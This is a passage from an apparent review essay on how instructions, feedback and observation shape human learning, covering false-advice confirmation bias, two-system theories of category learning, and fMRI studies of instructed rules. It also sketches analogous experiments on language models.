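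Tardiff and colleagues point out that the same person could have both biases, although a model that included both would be hard to fit reliably. In *Characterizing the mechanisms of instructed reinforcement learning with fMRI pattern-similarity analysis*, Prentis, Tardiff and Thompson-Schill describe conflicting proposals in the field, including another in which the prefrontal cortex weakens learning signals in general.

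### Genes, brain stimulation and schizophrenia

Evidence about the brain could decide between the accounts. In *Dopaminergic genes predict individual differences in susceptibility to confirmation bias*, Doll, Hutchison and Frank (2011) found that variants of two genes linked to dopamine in the striatum predicted how well people learned from good and bad outcomes. The same variants predicted how far people inflated outcomes that agreed with the advice and neglected those that disagreed, which fits the distortion account. But Tardiff and colleagues mention a later reanalysis with a different model, in which the effect of one of these variants was instead described as a bias in choice.

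The 2011 experiment also found that people with the Met variant of the COMT gene, which slows the breakdown of dopamine in the prefrontal cortex, stuck more closely to false advice during training. Tardiff and colleagues only partly replicated this. They found no difference when, like the earlier experiment, they compared everyone with the variant to everyone without it. The effect appeared only in people with two copies, a group of just 15.

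Tardiff and colleagues also passed a weak electric current through the scalp over the left prefrontal cortex, hoping to strengthen its influence. After adjusting for performance on the comparison pair, they found that people who received the current were slower to abandon the advice between the first and second blocks of training. This was the only significant result among the regression's sixteen terms for stimulation (p = 0.03). The current had no detectable effect on the test, and reversing its direction had no measurable effect. These results are weak evidence that the prefrontal cortex causes the bias.

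Schizophrenia offers another test, because it may disrupt communication between the prefrontal cortex and the striatum. If the bias depends on that communication, patients should be harder to mislead. An earlier experiment with 48 patients and 38 healthy people found that they were. Frydecka and colleagues then tested 102 patients and 120 healthy people and found no significant difference in how strongly the false statement influenced them (p = 0.441). Healthy people did overcome the bias faster. The larger experiment leaves little reason to rely on the smaller one, although it does not prove that the groups were equally biased.

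People's tendency to follow false advice in this task is well established, then, and its mechanism is not.

### When the advice is true

Trusting advice is often useful. In a news release from Brown University (2011), Michael Frank, one of the researchers behind these experiments, suggested that the bias may be a by-product of a system that makes learning more efficient. A person who believes a high-voltage sign, for example, doesn't have to test the danger themselves, though the same trust can make them lose money if they are advised to play a slot machine that does not pay.

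Li, Delgado and Phelps (2011), in *How instructed knowledge modulates the neural systems of reward learning*, told people the true probability that each cue would bring a reward. People performed better with this information than without it, and their brains responded less to feedback. Activity related to reinforcement learning fell in the nucleus accumbens (the lower part of the striatum), the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the hippocampal region. This fall was correlated with activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the upper part of the lateral prefrontal cortex. Li and colleagues proposed that this region adjusts responses to outcomes according to how useful the outcomes are.

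The proposal makes sense for true advice. If a person knows that a cue wins 75% of the time, a win still differs from the expected value by 0.25, but the person learns nothing new about the odds, so the best learning rate is zero. This mechanism shrinks the effect of both wins and losses, whereas distortion treats them differently.

It could also make false advice hard to correct. If the advice sets V(D) at 0.9 and reduces the learning rate to 0.05, the four outcomes in the earlier example would lower V(D) only to 0.78. But Li and colleagues gave people accurate odds, so their experiment does not show that this happens.

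Other evidence supports the idea that instructions change how much an outcome counts. In *Adaptive behaviour and feedback processing integrate experience and instruction in reinforcement learning*, Schiffer, Siletti and colleagues (2017) told participants how reliable the feedback was or how changeable the environment was, without naming a winning option. Participants' behaviour and electrical activity recorded from the scalp indicated that these instructions altered how informative they took the feedback to be.

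The evidence that the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex produces such adjustments is mostly correlational. In the fear experiment, Atlas and colleagues found that people whose left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex responded more to the instructions showed larger reversals in parts of the striatum and the orbitofrontal region. The group difference that led them to this area was not statistically significant after correction for the number of places they had searched. The area might send the instructions' effects to the striatum, or it might be more active in people who pay closer attention to instructions.

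### Watching somebody else choose

Another person's choice can work like advice. In Burke and colleagues' model, when participants saw only the other player's choice, it first pushed them towards the same picture, and their own outcome then refined the picture's value, V. When participants could also see the other player's outcome, the first step used that outcome instead of the choice. For example, if seeing the other player win has raised V to 0.55, and the participant then chooses the same picture and loses, a learning rate of 0.2 lowers V to 0.44.

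The scans give some reason to think that the brain combines the two sources of information into a common value. When participants saw only the other player's choices, activity in the lower striatum followed the prediction errors for their own outcomes, provided that the expectations behind those errors included what they had learned by watching. When Burke and colleagues recalculated the errors as if participants had ignored the other player, the activity no longer followed them. A pure override account would predict the opposite, because the striatum would learn only from the participant's own rewards and the other player would influence only the later choice.

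This leaves open how verbal advice works. The striatum did not respond detectably to the other player's choice, even at a lenient statistical threshold, so the observed choice must have affected the value by some other route, perhaps through the lateral prefrontal cortex. A combined value also does not imply a confirmation bias, because an observer can start with a higher expectation and still weigh wins and losses evenly.

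Instead of copying another person's choice, an observer can also infer what that person wants and use that to decide what to do. Suppose a colleague who drinks only tea always goes to the café on the left. Someone who prefers coffee would gain nothing by copying the colleague, but could infer that the café on the left has good tea and try the other one. The two strategies also differ when circumstances change. If the cafés swap premises, a tea drinker who copied the turn to the left ends up in the wrong café, while one who inferred the colleague's goal can go to the tea café's new location. In the experiment by Burke and colleagues, both players faced the same pictures and wanted the same outcomes, so copying and inferring the goal usually led to the same choice.

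### False advice in a prompt

One prediction is that a stated rule will bias how language models use later evidence. To test this, a researcher could write a prompt that falsely describes symbol D as the best, follow it with a list of outcomes in which D mostly loses, and ask the model to choose a symbol. The researcher would then compare the model's choices with those it makes when given the same list without the false statement.

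A higher rating for D would not by itself confirm a human-like bias, because any learner that gives some weight to what it is told should start with a higher expectation for D, and that expectation should take a while to fade. The distortion account predicts, more specifically, that even when the model rates D and an unpraised symbol equally, a win should raise D's rating more than the other symbol's, and a loss should lower D's rating less. The researcher could check this by recording the probability that the model chooses each symbol after every outcome in the list.

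Another test is to place the false statement either before or after the list of outcomes. In the usual kind of transformer, the vectors for earlier tokens cannot depend on later ones, so a statement placed after the list can change only how the model uses its representations of the outcomes. A statement placed before the list can also change the representations themselves. If the false statement caused more bias when it came first, this would suggest that it distorts the representations, provided that moving a neutral statement in the same way did not produce a similar difference.

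The effect of retracting false advice would be harder to interpret in a language model than in people. The learning rule for the striatum keeps only a running value, so it cannot correct a distorted value by going back to the original outcomes. A prompt still contains the full list of outcomes, which a model can use again after reading that the advice was false. A quick recovery would therefore not rule out that the advice had distorted what the model first learned from those outcomes.

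Training avoids this problem because the model cannot look back at the outcomes afterwards. A researcher could train a model by reinforcement learning with the false statement in every prompt, then remove the statement. The model should then avoid D if the statement had only overridden an accurate value, but still prefer D if the statement had distorted learning. The human experiments give a reason to run this test, but they do not predict its result because the two accounts are still hard to tell apart.

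## Learning categories: two brain systems or one?

In the experiments on false advice, people were given advice and then gathered evidence about it. In most experiments on category learning, nobody states the rule. Participants see examples, either with the correct answers or with feedback on their own guesses, and must work out how to sort new ones. Some psychologists think people do this with two brain systems, one for rules they can put into words and one for associations they can't. Others think one system is enough.

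### Two ways to sort lines

Suppose an experimenter shows people lines that vary in length and steepness, and scores each line from 0 to 100 on both features. In the first task, lines with a length score below 50 belong to category A and the rest to category B. Psychologists call this a rule-based task because the rule is easy to state ("short lines are A"). In the second task, a line belongs to A if its length score is higher than its steepness score. A line with a length score of 70 is an A if its steepness score is 40 but a B if its steepness score is 90, so length alone does not determine the category. The verbal rule "A if it is longer than it is steep" is hard to interpret because length and angle have no common unit. Psychologists call this an information-integration task.

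On a chart with length on the horizontal axis and steepness on the vertical axis, a vertical line separates the categories in the first task and a diagonal line separates them in the second. People who sort by length alone in the second task can still get 75% to 80% right, so a score in that range does not show that they have learned to combine length and steepness.

The best-known two-system theory is COVIS, short for "COmpetition between Verbal and Implicit Systems", which the psychologist Gregory Ashby and colleagues proposed in 1998. *A neurocomputational theory of how explicit learning bootstraps early procedural learning* describes its two parts. The explicit system tries out rules such as "short lines are A" and keeps the current rule in working memory. It depends on the prefrontal cortex, the medial temporal lobe (which includes the hippocampus) and other regions, including part of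 the striatum. The procedural system links what a person sees to a movement, such as pressing the left key, through connections between the cortex and another part of the striatum. An unexpected reward releases dopamine, which strengthens the connections that had just been active.

Both systems can produce an answer on each trial. In COVIS, the answer with more weight controls the response, and that weight depends on the system's confidence and past success. The explicit system starts with a large advantage, so people begin by trying simple rules even in the diagonal task. The procedural system takes over only if those rules keep failing.

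COVIS implies that describing the best strategy in advance should help much more in the rule-based task, and an experimental test supported this. It also implies that different kinds of interference should affect the two tasks. *Ego depletion interferes with rule-defined category learning but not non-rule-defined category learning* lists results showing that keeping working memory busy with a second task impaired rule-based learning but had little effect on non-rule-based learning, while swapping the response keys did the reverse.

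### Patients who learn without remembering

Some of the evidence for two systems is older than COVIS and comes from the weather prediction task. Participants see one, two or three of four cards and predict rain or sunshine. In the version that *What Is the Weather Prediction Task Good for?* describes, one card goes with rain 75% of the time and another with sunshine 75% of the time, while each of the other two goes with its more likely outcome only 57% of the time. The same combination of cards can be followed by rain on one trial and sunshine on the next, so remembering a single trial helps little.

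In Knowlton, Squire and Gluck's *Probabilistic classification learning in amnesia*, patients with amnesia improved at the game from 50% to about 65% correct, at the same rate as healthy people. *A neostriatal habit learning system in humans* (Knowlton, Mangels and Squire, 1996) then compared amnesic patients with patients who had Parkinson's disease. The amnesic patients learned the game normally but had very poor memory of the training session. The patients with Parkinson's disease remembered the session but failed to learn the game.

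This is a double dissociation between learning to predict the weather and remembering the session. Both groups learned from feedback, so the result does not compare feedback with observation. The evidence from amnesic patients is also less secure than it looks. In *Category learning and the memory systems debate*, Poldrack and Foerde (2008) discuss a later experiment in which younger amnesic patients did worse than healthy people of their age. They suggest that young healthy people have better conscious memory to use in the game, so losing it harms young patients' performance more.

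### Guessing or looking at the answer

In *Interactive memory systems in the human brain* (2001), Russell Poldrack and colleagues used brain scans to compare learning from feedback with learning from observation. Some healthy participants guessed the outcome from cues and then received feedback, while others saw the cues and outcome together. The two groups performed similarly. The striatum was more active in the feedback group, and the medial temporal lobe was more active in the observation group. Across individuals, more activity in one region was associated with less in the other. Competition between the two systems could explain this pattern, but so could differences in the strategies people chose.

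Scientific American's *Imaging Study Reveals Competition Between Brain's Memory Centers* describes a second experiment in which the medial temporal lobe was also active at the start of learning from feedback, but the basal ganglia, the group of structures that includes the striatum, quickly took over. So even the feedback version engaged both supposed systems.

*Cortico-striatal contributions to feedback-based learning* (Shohamy, Myers and colleagues, 2004) tested whether patients with Parkinson's disease would have trouble learning from feedback but not from observation. Participants predicted whether a Mr Potato Head toy wanted vanilla or chocolate ice cream from its hat, moustache, glasses and bow tie. A toy with the hat wanted vanilla 80% of the time, and one with the bow tie 20%. In the feedback version, participants guessed 200 times and earned a tip for each correct guess. In the observation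 version, they looked at 100 toys already holding their ice cream and then took a test without feedback.

The patients did worse than healthy people when learning from feedback but about as well when learning by observation. The difference between the two versions was statistically significant, but the groups were small. Shohamy and colleagues tested 28 patients and 28 healthy people and excluded 18 of the 56 for not reaching 60% correct, which left only eight patients in the feedback version. Learning by observation was not easy, since those excluded included six of the 15 healthy people in that version.

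The versions also differed in more than feedback, since only the feedback version involved guessing, pressing a key to answer and winning tips during training. The patients were taking a drug that raises dopamine levels and can itself impair some kinds of thinking. The feedback version also showed the toy with its ice cream after every guess, so the patients could have ignored their own guesses and learned from these pictures, as the observers did. It is unclear why they didn't, but Shohamy and colleagues suggest that they may have had trouble switching strategies.

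### Ashby's comparison of the two tasks

Ashby, Maddox and Bohil (2002) tested a more specific prediction of COVIS. The procedural system needs a reward soon after a response, so it should learn poorly from observation, where the label appears before the line. The explicit system can hold the label and the line in working memory, so the order should hardly affect it. Observation should therefore impair learning on the diagonal task but have little effect on the rule-based one.

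Eighty students trained on lines like those in the example. Half saw the category label, "A" or "B", before each line, and the other half saw it afterwards. Within each half, only some had to press a key during training. Every student went through ten blocks of 80 lines, which alternated between training and tests without feedback.

In the last test, students who had seen the label afterwards did substantially better on the diagonal task, but the order made little difference on the rule-based task. The order also seemed to change how people sorted the diagonal categories. Among those who pressed a key in training, a simple rule best described 70% of the answer patterns in the last two tests for people trained by observation, and 30% for people trained with feedback.

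Pressing a key during training made no significant difference, which is hard to reconcile with COVIS because its procedural system is supposed to attach stimuli to movements. Ashby and colleagues replied that students who didn't press a key might have imagined a response.

Scores on the rule-based task were also close to perfect, which left feedback little room to help. A second experiment with 20 students moved the categories closer together. Observation and feedback still did not differ significantly, but each condition had only five students. Students who sorted by steepness still averaged 94%, so the task had become clearly harder only for those who sorted by length.

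### A fairer comparison

Edmunds, Milton and Wills, in *Feedback can be superior to observational training*, pointed out that whether people could state the rule was not the only difference between the two tasks in the 2002 experiment. One task required a single feature and the other required two. The tasks also differed in how many errors people made and in how far apart the categories were relative to their spread.

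For a better match, they replaced the one-feature rule with "short, upright lines are A, and all others are B". This rule is easy to state but uses both features. They trained 80 people, 20 in each condition, on 600 lines each. The advantage of feedback over observation was now similar in both tasks. Their Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, was 0.18, so the results were between five and six times as probable if this advantage was the same in both tasks as if it differed by around 15 percentage points, roughly the difference in the earlier data.

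In a follow-up with 40 people and an easier version of the two-feature rule, feedback was still better. The number of relevant features is therefore a more likely explanation for the 2002 result than the error rate or the spacing of the categories.

When participants described their strategies, 45% of those who gave one in the rule-based task stated the correct rule, while nobody in the diagonal task did. So the tasks did differ in how easily people could put them into words, yet feedback helped equally in both. This is evidence against a possible defense of COVIS, that the two-feature rule was so demanding that people fell back on the procedural system. Edmunds and colleagues also found that, among participants whose answers seemed to fit a diagonal border, everyone who could report a strategy described an explicit rule instead. The standard method of identifying procedural learners from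 their answers may therefore misclassify people who are using rules.

Maddox, Ashby and colleagues (2004) reported another well-known dissociation in *Disrupting feedback processing interferes with rule-based but not information-integration category learning*. Doing a memory task immediately after feedback impaired only rule-based learning. Edmunds and colleagues cite later work by Stanton and Nosofsky that traced this difference to the spacing of the categories. In *The Effect of Concurrent Auditory Working Memory Task in Auditory Category Learning*, a memory load impaired performance on both kinds of task, possibly because most participants used simple rules for both.

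Defenders of COVIS have a good answer to the general complaint about difficulty. *Categorization* notes that experimenters can turn the rule-based task into the diagonal one by rotating all the examples 45 degrees on the chart, which leaves the distances between them unchanged. If the rule-based task were easier for every learner, animals should learn it faster too. According to *Selective attention in rat visual category learning* (Broschard, Kim and colleagues, 2019), people and monkeys learn the rule-based task faster than the diagonal one, but pigeons do not, and neither did the rats in that study.

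So the rule-based task is easier only for some species. But those species don't necessarily have a second learning system. They might just be better at attending to one feature and ignoring another. The rat results also make it harder to explain the difference by the presence of a prefrontal cortex, because rats have one, although it is less differentiated than a monkey's. *REFRESH* presents a one-system model of how people weigh features and considers how many of the dissociations the model could explain.

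### State-trace analysis

An effect on one task and not another can come from the scale on which the experimenter measures performance. State-trace analysis avoids this problem by looking only at the order of the scores. These invented results, in percentages of correct answers, show how it works:

| Training | Rule-based task | Diagonal task |
|---|---|---|
| Observation, early | 70 | 55 |
| Feedback, early | 82 | 62 |
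| Observation, late | 94 | 75 |
| Feedback, late | 95 | 88 |

Late in training, feedback adds 13 points in the diagonal task and only one in the rule-based task. A single quantity, such as the amount learned, could explain this apparent dissociation, because the rule-based score has nearly reached its limit and can hardly rise further. Both columns rise from top to bottom, and if we plot the diagonal score against the rule-based score for each row, a single rising curve can pass through all four points.

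Now suppose that the last row had been 85 and 88. Late feedback would then be worse than late observation in the rule-based task and better in the diagonal one. No rising curve could pass through both points, so no single quantity that improves both scores could explain them. *In Search of the Factors Behind Naive Sentence Judgments* calls this breaking the line. The analysis extends the reasoning behind a double dissociation to any number of conditions. Real scores contain noise, however, so a small reversal may be due to chance.

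When Edmunds and colleagues plotted their data in this way, the points seemed to form one rising curve. They judged this by eye and acknowledged that a firm conclusion would need a statistical test. A single curve is also weak evidence against two systems, because two systems that improve together would produce the same curve.

Two curves do not prove that there are two systems either. Edmunds and colleagues cite work by Yeates and colleagues and by Ashby in which models that most researchers would call single systems produced two curves when one parameter changed (attention to a feature in one model, the learning rate in the other). State-trace analysis counts the quantities that must vary to explain the scores, and one system can contain several of them.

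### What one system has to explain

Nosofsky and Zaki proposed a one-system explanation of amnesia in which people recognize and classify things by comparing them with the same stored examples. In this account, patients have weaker memories, and recognition suffers more because it is the more sensitive test. Poldrack and Foerde object that the patient E.P. learned categories of dot patterns completely normally with no conscious memory of the examples. If one weak memory supported both abilities, he should have been at least slightly impaired at classification.

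Other one-system theorists answered that people can learn these categories during the test. Healthy people scored above chance after a fake study phase in which they saw no patterns. In a later experiment, patients with Alzheimer's disease classified objects better after real study than without it, although they could not recognize the objects they had studied. So people can learn during the test, but this does not explain the whole effect.

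The results from patients with Parkinson's disease are harder to explain with one system. Nosofsky and Zaki suggested that these patients may have trouble choosing a response. Poldrack and Foerde replied that this adds a second mechanism under another name, and that patients who learned by observation could choose responses normally. Their reply depends heavily on the small experiment by Shohamy and colleagues.

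A scanning experiment by Foerde and colleagues provides better evidence because the same people learned two versions of the weather game, one while counting tones and the other without distraction. When later tested without distraction, they were about equally accurate on both. But accuracy on the version learned without distraction was correlated with activity in the medial temporal lobe, and accuracy on the version learned while counting tones was correlated with activity in the striatum. These are correlations, but unequal accuracy cannot explain the difference between them.

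Experiments without brain scans have produced mixed evidence about how much learning from feedback differs from learning by observation. In Li, Fu and colleagues' *Paired-Associate and Feedback-Based Weather Prediction Tasks Support Multiple Category Learning Systems* (2016), reducing the training time from seven seconds to three lowered accuracy after people learned from observed pairs, but not after they learned from feedback. In contrast, *Self-insight in probabilistic categorization* describes an experiment in which people learned the stronger cues first with both methods and could report that these cues were more important. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that feedback produces unconscious habits and observation produces conscious knowledge.

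Poldrack and Foerde concede that dissociations alone do not prove that there are multiple systems and that hardly any task depends on only one system. They base their case for multiple systems on the agreement between findings from patients, brain scans and animal experiments. This is good evidence that the striatum is especially important for learning from feedback. It gives less support to COVIS's further claim that the brain divides category learning according to whether a person can state the rule.

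### A new language and three artificial learners

*Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the question by comparing people's brains with small language models. Over seven days, 102 adults learned Brocanto2, an artificial language about moves in a board game. They judged whether sentences were grammatical and received feedback on each judgment. The researchers scanned their brains on the first day and tested them on new sentences on the last.

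The researchers also trained three two-layer transformers with the same design. One learned to predict the next word, one learned to classify sentences as grammatical or not from the correct answers, and one learned to do both. The prediction model produced new grammatical sentences 91% of the time, and the classification model judged every test sentence correctly. The combined model scored 96% and 97% on these two tests, respectively. People's best average score for judging grammaticality was 79%.

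Yang and colleagues compared models with brains by measuring how differently a model represented each pair of items and how much brain activity differed for the same pair. If pairs that differ a lot in the model also differ a lot in brain activity, the two representations have a similar structure.

The prediction model explained the largest unique share of the brain activity shared across people, even though they were learning from feedback. But brain activity that matched the feedback model better predicted who would do well with new sentences on day seven. Another model, trained on reward signals, did not significantly help explain the shared activity or predict performance.

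This is a difference between two kinds of analysis of the same brains, and it does not show that prediction and feedback use separate brain systems. The comparison between the models is also imperfect, because the prediction model never received feedback and the two models were trained on different inputs. In addition, a model trained to predict every word may need to represent details of a sentence that are unnecessary for judging its grammaticality. Those details could appear in the brain activity of anyone who reads the sentence, whatever they are learning from.

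One kind of learner can form very different representations when trained towards two different goals. The internal representations of the prediction and feedback models were almost unrelated, with correlations of about 0.08 between corresponding layers, even though both models had the same architecture and learned by adjusting their weights to reduce an error.

### Claiming two mechanisms in a language model

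Suppose that switching off some attention heads lowers a model's accuracy with demonstrations from 88% to 75%, but its accuracy with instructions only from 95% to 94%. These are the late scores from the invented table, and the same objection applies, because accuracy with instructions may be so close to its limit that moderate damage hardly affects it. The researcher should make the two conditions equally difficult and check that they depend on the same number of features. Otherwise, the experiment could repeat the problem with the 2002 comparison of one-feature and two-feature categories.

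The researcher can then switch off many different sets of heads, each time starting from the same intact model and using thousands of test questions, and plot accuracy with instructions against accuracy with demonstrations. If switching off set A leaves the model more accurate with instructions but less accurate with demonstrations than switching off set B does, and the same pattern appears with new questions, a single quantity such as overall damage cannot explain the results.

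As with patients, even a reliable reversal could mean only that the model takes in instructions and demonstrations separately but then uses the same later layers for both. To test this, the researcher could save the internal activity that an instruction produces and insert it while the model answers from demonstrations of a different rule. If the model switches to the instructed rule, at least some of the later layers can use a rule from either source.

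## The same simple rules told, watched and discovered

Fregni and colleagues made the most direct human comparison of being told, watching and trying, by teaching the same people very simple rules in all three ways. Each rule linked one drawing to one of four buttons under the fingers of the right hand. This design avoided much of the trouble with many comparisons in category learning, which are hard to interpret because the tasks differed in more than the way people learned.

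### One experiment, three ways of learning

The 80 participants worked through 24 short blocks in the scanner, eight for each way of learning. Every block had four new drawings and began with a one-word instruction to remember, try or observe. In the learning stage, each drawing appeared four times above a row of four drawn buttons.

In the instruction blocks, the correct button was black, and participants only had to look. In the trial-and-error blocks, they pressed a button, saw it turn black on the screen, and then read "correct" or "wrong". In the observation blocks, they pressed nothing, saw one of the drawn buttons turn black, and then read "correct" or "wrong".

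The researchers tested participants in groups of five so that observers would see runs of mistakes similar to those of people who had to guess. Each observer saw the sequence of correct and wrong outcomes that a member of the previous group had produced by trial and error, and the first group saw sequences based on pilot data. Only the guessers chose and moved, so an effect limited to trial and error would suggest that it came from acting, while an effect also found in observation would suggest that it came from feedback and mistakes.

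After 16 trials, participants began a performance stage. Each drawing appeared four more times, and they pressed the button they had learned, without feedback on individual trials. This stage was the same in every block, so any difference in brain activity during it would have to come from how participants had learned the rule.

Participants carried out instructed rules faster than rules they had discovered (p = 0.015) or watched (p < 0.001). They were also more accurate with instructed rules than with watched ones (p = 0.002), but not significantly more accurate than with discovered ones. Fregni and colleagues suggest that seeing wrong pairings interferes with learning the right one, and that making the responses oneself partly makes up for this. Another, simpler explanation is that instructed participants saw the correct pairing more often. They saw it four times, while someone who found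 the right button on the third attempt saw it at most twice.

### Brain activity during and after learning

In all three modes, as learning went on, activity fell in frontal and parietal control regions and rose in the default mode network, a set of regions usually more active when people are not busy with a task. Both changes would make sense if the task was getting easier.

The modes also differed. The lower striatum became more active over the instruction trials, but in trial and error it was fairly active from the start, perhaps because of the feedback. Activity in the anterior insula, the middle of the cingulate cortex and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex fell more steeply in trial and error than in the other modes. These regions respond to uncertainty and to the need to try something different, which are both greatest when a person has just started guessing.

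In the performance stage, the researchers found no region where average activity set one mode apart from the other two, even without correcting for the number of places tested. But the test was different in the learning stage, where they looked for changes in activity across repetitions instead of comparing averages. In both stages, a region could count as specific to one mode if its activity in that mode differed clearly from its activity in just one of the other two. This lenient criterion makes the labels "specific to instruction" and "specific to trial and error" less secure. It also makes the absence of differences during performance slightly more convincing, because no region met even that criterion.

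Studies of the connections between regions have found a similar mixture. In *The connected learning brain* (2025), the networks that people use for a task became more separate from the default mode network in all three modes, but each mode also had its own features. *Network mechanisms of intentional learning* (Hampshire, Hellyer and colleagues, 2016) found that negative feedback brought extra input from the striatum to the lateral frontal networks. That study taught 17 people by instruction and 14 others by feedback, so differences between the two groups could also come from the people or the procedure.

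### Looking for the rules themselves

Fregni and colleagues also looked for individual rules in the voxel patterns. They calculated a score by correlating the patterns from two appearances of the same drawing and subtracting the typical correlation between different drawings in the same block. For example, correlations of 0.30 for the same drawing and 0.28 for different ones would give a score of 0.02. A score reliably above zero means that the region's activity differs between rules. The researchers left out each drawing's first appearance, when most guesses were wrong.

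They calculated the score within each stage and then between the stages, to find out whether the patterns from learning were still present during performance. The p-values for the main regions were:

| Region | Patterns differ between rules | Patterns carry over to performance | Modes differ within stages | Modes differ in carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral prefrontal cortex | < 0.001 | 0.050 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
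| Parietal cortex | < 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| Premotor cortex | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 0.37 | 0.89 |
| Left motor cortex | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.001 or less |

In the lateral prefrontal cortex, how people had learned made no significant difference to the scores (F = 0.46, p = 0.63). The parietal and premotor results were similar, although some parts of the parietal cortex showed small differences that depended on both the mode and the stage. Fregni and colleagues concluded that the representations people form at first guide their later performance "irrespective of how they are acquired".

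The motor cortex was an exception. During learning, its activity patterns differed between instructed rules, even though participants were not moving and its average activity was very weak. The researchers take this as a sign that people silently rehearse the movement they have been told to make. The patterns did not reliably differ between watched rules. In the primary motor cortex, instructed rules also carried over to performance better than watched ones did (p = 0.013). Discovered rules carried over most strongly in the motor region as a whole, which is unsurprising because people pressed buttons in both stages only in those blocks.

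### Does it stop mattering how a rule was learned?

The claim that the modes share the same rule representations depends heavily on tests that found no difference, and the measurements were imprecise. The paper's statistics imply an average score of about 0.0023 in the lateral prefrontal cortex. They also imply a larger margin of error, about 0.003, on the difference between any two modes, so one mode could have produced prefrontal patterns more than twice as distinct as another's. The premotor scores are only somewhat more precise.

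Even if rules could be decoded equally well however they were learned, the brain could still encode them differently in each case. Each block had its own drawings, so the researchers never compared the pattern for a rule that someone had been told with the pattern for the same rule when someone had discovered it. This comparison is difficult in people because a person can learn a given rule for the first time only once. A partial solution would be to train a classifier to tell index-finger rules from ring-finger rules using only instructed blocks, and then test it on trial-and-error blocks. If it succeeded, the two modes would share at least a code for the response.

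The prefrontal evidence is also weakest in the performance stage, which matters most for the conclusion. On its own, that stage produced no significant patterns in either the ventrolateral (lower) part of the lateral prefrontal cortex (p = 0.30) or the dorsolateral part (p = 0.98). Fregni and colleagues point out that participants knew the rules well by then, and suggest that the comparison between stages can detect fainter patterns because it uses more pairs of trials. Both points are reasonable, but if the prefrontal cortex matters less once people know a rule well, other regions may be guiding the action. The parietal and premotor results support the conclusion better.

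Each drawing in a block had only one rule, so a region that responded to the drawing and ignored the button would also have scored above zero. Fregni and colleagues rely on an earlier experiment to rule this out for the prefrontal cortex. In *Neural representation of newly instructed rule identities during early implementation trials*, Ruge, Schäfer and colleagues (2019) gave 70 people new pairings of words and fingers. In some blocks, people had to memorize the pairings. In others, an on-screen cue showed the correct finger every time, so they didn't have to. Patterns in the visual and sensorimotor cortex distinguished between the pairings in both kinds of block, but patterns in the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex did so only when people had to remember them.

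This control is good, but it covers only instructed rules. Nobody has run the same check for the watched and discovered rules in the later experiment, so the prefrontal patterns for those rules could still partly reflect the drawings.

The experiment makes it unlikely that people use largely different brain regions to apply the rules depending on how they learned them, since a region used only for instructed rules would probably have stood out in average activity. It doesn't establish that the rules end up in the same form in the brain however they were learned.

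### From words to movements

Participants applied instructed rules faster, even though they had never pressed a button for them during learning. The usual explanation is that people first store an instruction in verbal or symbolic form and then convert it into a readiness to act, often before they need it.

Fregni and colleagues describe an experiment that separated the two forms by asking people either to carry out an instruction later or only to recall it. While people were reading the instruction, researchers could decode it from frontal and parietal regions in both cases. During the delay that followed, they could decode it from those regions only if people were going to carry it out, so intending to act changed how the brain held the same information. When people were going to act, clearer patterns in visual regions also went with faster responses.

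Conversion can begin without any practice. In several experiments, an instruction that people had never carried out slowed them down in another task that called for a different response. For example, someone who has been told that they will later have to press left for a house may be slower to press right for a house in the meantime.

Another experiment in the same review of earlier work suggests that people also go through a verbal stage when they learn by doing. It used items with similar-sounding names, which are hard to keep apart when people rehearse them in words. The similar names hurt performance for only a few practice trials after instruction, but people learning by trial and error needed about three times as many trials to reach the same level. People seem to depend on words for longer when they have to find the rule themselves, perhaps because they must also keep track of the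 buttons they have ruled out.

In the experiments by Ruge and colleagues, the prefrontal patterns from the first and second uses of an instructed rule already resembled each other. The patterns remained detectable over later uses, while average prefrontal activity fell quickly. At the same time, activity in the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex became more closely linked to activity in the front part of the striatum. The researchers suggest that the prefrontal cortex supplies the rule immediately and that interaction with the striatum makes applying the rule more fluent.

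Monkeys that learned by trial and error showed a different order. Their behaviour improved a few trials before nerve cells in the lateral prefrontal cortex began to distinguish between the rules, while cells in the striatum followed the improvement directly. Ruge and colleagues note that the difference could be due to the way of learning, the species, or the part of the prefrontal cortex that each group studied. Fregni and colleagues could not settle the matter because they averaged over several appearances of each drawing, so they could not tell whether the prefrontal patterns came before or after the first correct responses.

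### An instruction as a small program

A rule such as "house, left" needs very little conversion. In *Distinct contributions of the caudate nucleus, rostral prefrontal cortex, and parietal cortex*, Stocco, Lebiere and colleagues (2012) studied instructions that people had to work through step by step. Participants learned a code in which letters stood for arithmetic operations, so that "AExDy" meant "divide x by 3, add 1 to y, and multiply the results". They read a string, waited two to eight seconds, and then saw the values of x and y. With x = 6 and y = 3, they had to calculate 2 × 4 = 8.

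Participants had practised four of these strings the day before, and the other strings combined the same operations in new ways. The 20 people in the analysis got 96% of the answers right, and practice made no significant difference to accuracy. They took longer both to read the new strings and to carry them out. Since the individual operations were equally familiar, the extra time probably went into putting the instruction together and applying it.

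The delay let the researchers separate holding an instruction from using it. The left posterior parietal cortex was more active while people waited after a new string than after a practised one, which would make sense if this region holds a template of the task. The rostral prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain, was more active when people carried out new strings than practised ones. Its activity also fell most in the people who sped up most with practice. Stocco and colleagues propose that it links the current numbers to their places in the template. The caudate nucleus, part of the striatum, was more active while people carried out new strings than while they read them, so the researchers suggest that it directs information between the other regions.

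The data fit this division of labour but fall well short of establishing it. The caudate cluster contained only five voxels, and the rostral prefrontal region also came close to showing a difference during the delay, so it may hold part of the instruction too. The measurements show when each region was active, and the researchers inferred what it was doing partly from earlier studies.

The finding about the striatum is more convincing because it recurs across three experiments. The striatum became more active during instruction trials in the experiment by Fregni and colleagues, became more closely linked to the prefrontal cortex in the one by Ruge and colleagues, and was active in this one when people carried out new instructions. The three peaks in the right hemisphere lie within about 12 millimetres of one another. Activity in the striatum therefore does not necessarily mean that someone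 is learning by trial and error.

### Knowing a rule and failing to follow it

If people have to convert a stated rule before they can use it, a failure of that step could explain the goal neglect seen in some patients with frontal damage.

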